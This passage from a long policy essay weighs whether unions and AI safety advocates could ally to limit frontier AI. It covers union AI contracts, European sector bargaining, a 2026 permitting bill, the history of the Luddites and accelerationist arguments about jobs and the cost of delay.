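The contracts are a somewhat unfair test, though, because bargaining with employers couldn't have produced limits on frontier AI. A studio can promise not to scan an actor without her consent, but it has no control over whether Google trains models. The Massachusetts bill and the Oregon law are better evidence, since legislators could have restricted developers and chose narrower aims. Even so, the safety movement didn't negotiate any of these rules, so they show what unions pursue on their own. SAG-AFTRA's letter supporting SB 1047 shows that a union can pursue narrow protections and back a frontier AI bill in the same month.

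Contracts also expire. Both Hollywood agreements ran for about three years, so writers and actors had to negotiate again in 2026. A union that must keep defending the AI clauses it has already won has less time to work on AI protections for anyone else.

### Bargaining across a whole sector

Some of this narrowness may come from American labor law. Marty Manley, a former machinists' union leader, argues this in an essay for American Compass, a conservative think tank. New technology usually affects every worker in an industry, but American law lets a union bargain with at most one company at a time. A unionized company resists any deal on technology that its competitors don't have to match, and many unions become "reflexively hostile" to the technology. Manley regards Hollywood and the auto industry as exceptions because their agreements covered the leading companies. The auto workers won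 retraining, limits on layoffs in some plants, and a share of the profits.

In theory, broader bargaining might produce broader aims. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that an organization covering much of society bears more of the harm it causes, and so has more reason to avoid it. In the insurance example, the 1,000 handlers bore about $150 of the $50 million public cost. All 14.7 million American union members together would bear about $2.2 million, which is far more but still only about 4% of the total.

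Europe offers a partial test because many unions there already bargain for entire sectors. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) cites a survey in which 20% of European service unions had a collective agreement that addressed AI and 42% were discussing or negotiating one. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026) reports that the survey was conducted in 2023 and covered 148 unions in 32 countries, and that more agreements have since appeared across Europe, especially in Spain and Italy.

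Those agreements cover more workers than a single company's contract would, but the unions' most common priorities were still data protection, privacy, automated decisions and the right to challenge them. Spanish sector agreements in banking and insurance deal mostly with algorithms and transparency, and some add job guarantees or training. In Ireland, by contrast, the public service unions' 2024–2026 agreement with the government commits them to cooperate with new technology, including "maximising the benefits" of AI, Eurofound reports. Sector-wide bargaining may well be better for workers, but so far it has not led European service unions to bargain over limits on frontier AI.

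### The 2026 permitting bill

A bill that Congress passed on December 1, 2026 shows how a bargain that is good for some workers could speed up frontier development. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act shortens permitting for power lines, pipelines and solar farms, narrows environmental reviews and limits lawsuits. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reported that the House approved it by 249 to 176 and that President Trump had pledged to sign it. It is mostly about energy, but a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to new AI data centers. In return for easier building, the bill is supposed to make data center developers pay for their own power.

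Building trades unions supported the American Affordability and Jobs Act, as their earlier agreements with OpenAI suggested they would. In the International Brotherhood of Boilermakers' *Boilermakers Union applauds passage of Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the union's president said the bill meant "good-paying jobs and opportunities for our members." Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who backed the bill, expected it to create more than 100,000 jobs, most of them union jobs.

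Other unions fought it. *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026) lists nurses, teachers and flight attendants among the opponents, along with the ILWU, which had accepted mechanization in 1960. The letters from the ILWU and the flight attendants don't mention catastrophic risk. The ILWU objected to weaker environmental reviews and to data centers on public land, and the flight attendants' president wrote that voters distrust AI companies and want a say over what gets built near them.

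The bill is only indirect evidence about the alliance, since it was not a deal between unions and safety advocates. Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) found that it did some harm to the cause of data center opponents but was not an unqualified gift to the industry. Still, Leicht had suggested that job fears might lead politicians to make permits and power harder to get, and Congress instead made them easier to get, with help from unions that wanted the work.

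### Whether workplace rules would slow frontier work

Supporters of the alliance can reply that even narrow rules may affect frontier AI development by reducing its funding. AI companies train stronger models because they expect to sell them, and much of what they hope to sell is a substitute for paid labor. If the claims handlers' union had held out and blocked the purchase, the developer would have lost $15 million a year. Enough rules blocking such purchases could make training the next model a bad investment.

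Union contracts alone probably can't do this, because so few American workers have one. Laws would cover more workers, but a developer that lost customers in hospitals and ports could still sell to software firms or use its models to speed up its own research, which no rule about nurses or truck drivers would prevent.

One objection to Sterri and Skjelbred's plan is that AI could become dangerous long before it has replaced enough workers to cause a revolt. They answer that frontier models need enormous investment, and that "money will dry up" unless investors expect a profit. Companies therefore have to release products while they develop AI, so mass automation should come before the most dangerous systems.

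Another objection is that mass unemployment is itself dangerous, because it could leave skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI, or bring to power authoritarian governments that would never agree to a treaty. Critics might therefore prefer to slow automation. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that anyone could build a coalition for this before workers feel the threat. They also argue that a ban on deployment would be weak and temporary, and that investors "biding their time" could keep funding research until the ban ended. Companies would then release much stronger systems all at once, with less experience of how they behave in use.

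These two answers are compatible only if research funding depends mainly on what investors expect. Investors have no reason to pay for research if they think a deployment ban will last, but they can wait if they expect it to collapse. The second answer still weakens the first, because investors who can wait through a ban can also wait through years of slow sales, and dangerous systems could then arrive before mass automation.

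The evidence is mixed on how long investors would wait for returns. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that profitable technology companies with large cash flows are doing much of the current investing. They can wait longer than a startup that depends on loans. But he also cites the telecommunications boom, in which American companies' capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion by 2002 after investors stopped believing in the revenue. Workplace rules would have to damage expectations on that scale to cause a similar fall in investment, and requiring a human operator in every Massachusetts robotaxi would not do that.

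Unions and safety advocates could still disagree after winning a ban on frontier AI. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that a ban enforced by labor might stall alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, because workers could see that research as a step toward the systems that replace them. They hope labor movements would learn to distinguish alignment research from work on stronger capabilities. But safety advocates want to lift the ban once developers can prove that their systems are safe. Workers who backed the ban to keep their jobs have more to fear from a safe system, because employers would be more willing to buy it.

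## The charge of Luddism

Workers who support a ban on a technology because it threatens their jobs can expect opponents to call them Luddites. The word now means someone who fears or hates new technology, which is a poor description of the original Luddites.

### The original Luddites

In early nineteenth-century England, new machines were replacing skilled work with cheap labor. Wide stocking frames made low-quality goods that undercut trained knitters. Shearing frames finished woolen cloth, a job skilled croppers had done by hand. A power loom let one unskilled worker match the output of several handloom weavers. War with France had driven up food prices, and Parliament had outlawed unions. On March 11, 1811, knitters destroyed 63 wide frames in Arnold, near Nottingham, and similar attacks spread through the Midlands and the north. The attackers signed letters as Ned Ludd, who had supposedly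 smashed two stocking frames in a temper in 1779.

The Luddites targeted employers who broke wage agreements, and often sent a list of demands before breaking any machines. They wanted customary pay, properly trained workers and an end to shoddy goods. Some also tried lawful routes. A bill to regulate the stocking trade passed the House of Commons in 1812, but the Lords rejected it. The government sent about 12,000 troops and made machine breaking a capital crime. It hanged some Luddites and transported others overseas, and by 1816 it had crushed the movement.

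The Luddites were asking for workplace rules. They didn't ask anyone to stop inventing looms.

### What accelerationists have said

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) mentions Luddites once, as people who have howled alongside Communists while markets made everyone richer. Andreessen compares slowing AI down to murder because he thinks AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people, and the first name he lists for them is "existential risk". The list doesn't include unions, so he is mainly attacking safety advocates and regulators.

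In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng criticizes organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. He cites a British study which found that warnings about extinction had largely failed, while job loss and harm to children moved people to act. Ng doesn't mention unions, and he calls any job loss tragic. He asks whether critics hold a consistent position or just promote whatever works at the moment. That criticism might apply to a safety group that started warning about unemployment last year, but it clearly wouldn't apply to a union that has complained about automation for decades.

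Officials have come closer to attacking unions, though David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, mostly attacked safety advocates. Lichtenberg's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (2025) reports that he called fears of job loss overhyped in August 2025. Later that year he complained of a "doomer industrial complex." In October 2026 President Trump dismissed warnings that AI threatens jobs as a bluff, according to Arbetsvärlden's *Trump och facket krockar om AI inför mellanårsvalet* (2026), a Swedish report on his dispute with the unions. Shuler of the AFL-CIO had called AI the biggest threat to working people in her lifetime, but added that this was not about opposing technology.

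No leading accelerationist seems to have specifically attacked an alliance of unions and safety advocates, perhaps because such an alliance barely exists yet. Their arguments would still apply to it, and amount to three claims: that automation does not cause lasting unemployment, that its opponents are protecting their own position, and that delay does more harm than good.

### Whether automation causes lasting unemployment

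Economists use "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that new technology causes permanent unemployment. This belief rests on the "lump of labor" fallacy, the idea that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any task a machine takes over leaves less for people. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) gives the usual reply. Machines let firms produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and the firms that make those things hire the displaced workers. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers whom machines have made more productive.

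This argument has been roughly right for two centuries, but it was little comfort to the Luddites. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. A knitter who lost his trade in 1811 could be right to fear for his own future even if he was wrong to fear for his grandchildren's.

AI could break the pattern if it could do most of the new jobs too. Andreessen expects that if machines replaced all existing labor, prices would fall to almost nothing, demand would explode, and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet it. But they would have little reason to hire people if AI did the new work better and for less money.

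His manifesto has another answer, the theory of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. So people should always have some work left to do. But it doesn't follow that the work will pay well. If an AI system can do a $60,000 accountant's job for $3,000 a year, no employer will pay her much more than $3,000 to do it. Andreessen could reply that $3,000 will buy a great deal once AI has made everything cheap. That may be true of software and legal advice, but she also needs housing, and AI doesn't increase the supply of land.

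The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, even though horses presumably still had a comparative advantage in something.

So far, the employment figures look more like the old pattern than like Leontief's horses. Ng's *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (The Batch, May 2026) pointed out that US unemployment was 4.3% and that companies were still hiring plenty of software engineers, the workers most affected by AI tools. The same issue of his newsletter described the evidence as conflicting. Stanford economists had found falling employment in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while a Brookings study found that companies investing in AI hired more people.

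Layoffs that employers blame on AI are hard to interpret. Andreessen called AI the "silver bullet excuse" for companies that had hired too many people (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*), and Ng makes the same complaint. They have a point, since a chief executive would rather announce a productivity breakthrough than admit to overhiring.

Forecasts are more worrying than the current figures. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, said in July 2026 that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade, or about 1.5 million a year (Guggenheim 2026, *AI's Economic Reckoning*). American employers already lay off or fire roughly 20 million people a year, and most of them find other work. People displaced by AI might have a harder time, because their occupations would be shrinking everywhere at once.

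A much larger estimate, nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, deserves little weight. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, bases it on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks AI could perform.

If the accelerationists are right about jobs, unions would have a weaker case for bans on replacing staff, though not for limits on surveillance. Safety advocates would also have trouble recruiting workers who had lost nothing. But the case for limits on frontier AI would remain, because it depends on whether developers can control very capable systems, and someone could lose control of one even in an economy with full employment.

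### Whether opponents are protecting their own position

Some opponents of automation plainly are Luddites. Dockworkers want contracts that ban automated terminals because the terminals threaten their jobs. Andreessen also blames inequality on the sectors where government does most to keep new technology out, which he says are housing, education and health care. He doesn't mention unions, but teachers and nurses would take this as a criticism of them.

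Limits on frontier AI would protect incumbents less directly than laws that reserve jobs for humans. A nurse whose state has such a law gets a benefit that other workers don't. If a ban on superintelligence prevents a catastrophe, it saves her life along with everyone else's.

Accelerationists therefore look for other people who might profit. Andreessen says that paid AI safety experts have a financial reason to be alarmed, and Ng accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger to block open-source competitors. These suspicions are reasonable, but they do not fit all the evidence well. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many of them presumably own stock that would lose value in a long pause. A cynic could answer that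 a pause would also stop smaller rivals from catching up.

Supporters of the AI boom, including some unions, have interests too. Andreessen's firm and its founders have put $115 million into the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams. Mills Rodrigo found that without data centers, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier. In August an official of an electricians' local in the Washington area, which had taken on hundreds of apprentices, urged *New York Times* readers to support data centers. The president of an office workers' union replied in *The Guardian* that labor should unite against them. Both men had members to think of, though only the office workers' president sounded like a Luddite.

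### Whether delay costs more than it saves

The argument about delay depends on how much a pause would lower the chance of human extinction. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year pause would then result in 10 million more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the pause would save more lives than that in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points (10 million divided by 8.2 billion). Even if AI would prevent every death on Earth, about 62 million a year, the pause would only have to lower the chance by about 0.76 points. Counting future generations would make the required reduction much smaller.

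Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Fortune. If he is right, a year's pause that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth it even on the larger figure. Andreessen thinks the risk is essentially zero, because AI is not alive and is no more likely than a toaster to want anything. On that view, any delay does harm and brings no benefit. The disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and whether a pause would reduce it, and calling the pause murder doesn't help settle either question.

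Ng compares AI to nuclear power. He says that exaggerated fears held back nuclear plants, and that millions of people died early from the air pollution of the fuels used instead. The comparison is a good warning against counting only the harms of a new technology, but it helps his case only if fears about AI are exaggerated in the same way. Those fears include human extinction, which no reactor accident could have caused.

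Accelerationists have a better argument when they point to China. Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the single greatest risk, and Sacks warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). An American pause could raise the danger if it only handed the lead to a less careful developer. Safety advocates therefore need the treaties that the Sanders and Casar bill would seek.

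Limits on frontier AI could delay cures that need stronger models, but they need not stop researchers from using existing AI in medicine. In reply to the manifesto, Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown in medical AI. Some workplace rules can also lead to deaths, though a law requiring an actor's consent to a digital replica probably won't. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a law that makes them expensive to run will cause some fatal crashes.

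### The Luddites as a dispute over power

Some writers on the left accept the name Luddite. *We should all be Luddites* (Brookings, 2025) argues that the original Luddites, who were weavers and knitters, were fighting over who controlled the machines and who gained from them. Brian Merchant, who wrote a history of the Luddites, sees the same struggle today. He has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, and in *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) he describes bosses using new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilize them.

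This defense works well for unions but less well for safety advocates. The Brookings essay calls rules on AI development necessary but says they miss the core problem of who has power over deployment. A permanent ban on superintelligence is closer to the popular idea of Luddism than the Luddites' own demands were, because no wage agreement would make the technology acceptable to the ban's supporters. They can reply that they oppose this one technology but like most others.

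The Luddites' defeat has practical lessons for an alliance. They organized after machines had already weakened their bargaining position, and without legal unions they had few peaceful ways to apply pressure. Workers today can strike and vote before AI takes their jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan relies on the anger that follows mass layoffs, but by then workers will have lost much of their power to cause disruption by striking. The Luddites also rose up during a war with France, when the government had little patience for unrest, and a government that believes it is racing China might be similarly impatient.

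### The label as a political cost

Some opponents already call AI safety advocates "Yuddites," a blend of "Luddites" and the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of stopping superintelligence. An alliance with a union that wants to keep robots out of ports would make the label more convincing.

In early 2025, Leicht described three options for safety advocates. One was to side with incumbents and draw on a popular backlash against AI, as advocates had begun to do when they sought SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047. They would then lose access to officials like Sacks, who would no longer believe that safety policy was pro-technology.

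Safety advocates could instead side with the people who want AI to transform the economy. Many could do this sincerely, since they think advanced AI could be wonderful if developers got it right. But if voters turned on the industry, they might reject the safety agenda too.

Safety groups could also stay out of partisan alliances and offer technical proposals to whoever would listen, but then no politician would have much reason to fight for them. Staying out also works only if every safety group does it, because opponents can use one group's partisan alliance to discredit the rest. The groups have already failed to do this, since three of them signed the unions' letter to Congress in May 2026.

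Leicht did not say which option was best. The first has become relatively less damaging since he wrote, because the officials whom an alliance would offend have lost influence. By spring 2026, Leicht was warning accelerationists in *Failing the Future* that they were losing. Their political network, Leading the Future, had attacked Alex Bores, a New York legislator responsible for a moderate safety law, but the attacks mainly helped him raise money and become better known. The accelerationists had blocked regulation without proposing any of their own, so Leicht expected politicians to look elsewhere for answers by the 2028 election. The Luddite label may not frighten voters either. Mills Rodrigo cites a poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and measures against data centers did well in the midterms.

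Leicht warns safety advocates that the backlash could defeat their rivals without being a victory for them, because he expects populists to write worse laws than either side wants. He would prefer that moderate accelerationists back a federal bill with an active labor policy and outside oversight of AI companies. Politicians could then point to the bill when an opponent called for a pause. Unions want something like the labor policy, and safety advocates want the oversight, so the bill would give both a reason to settle for less than a pause.
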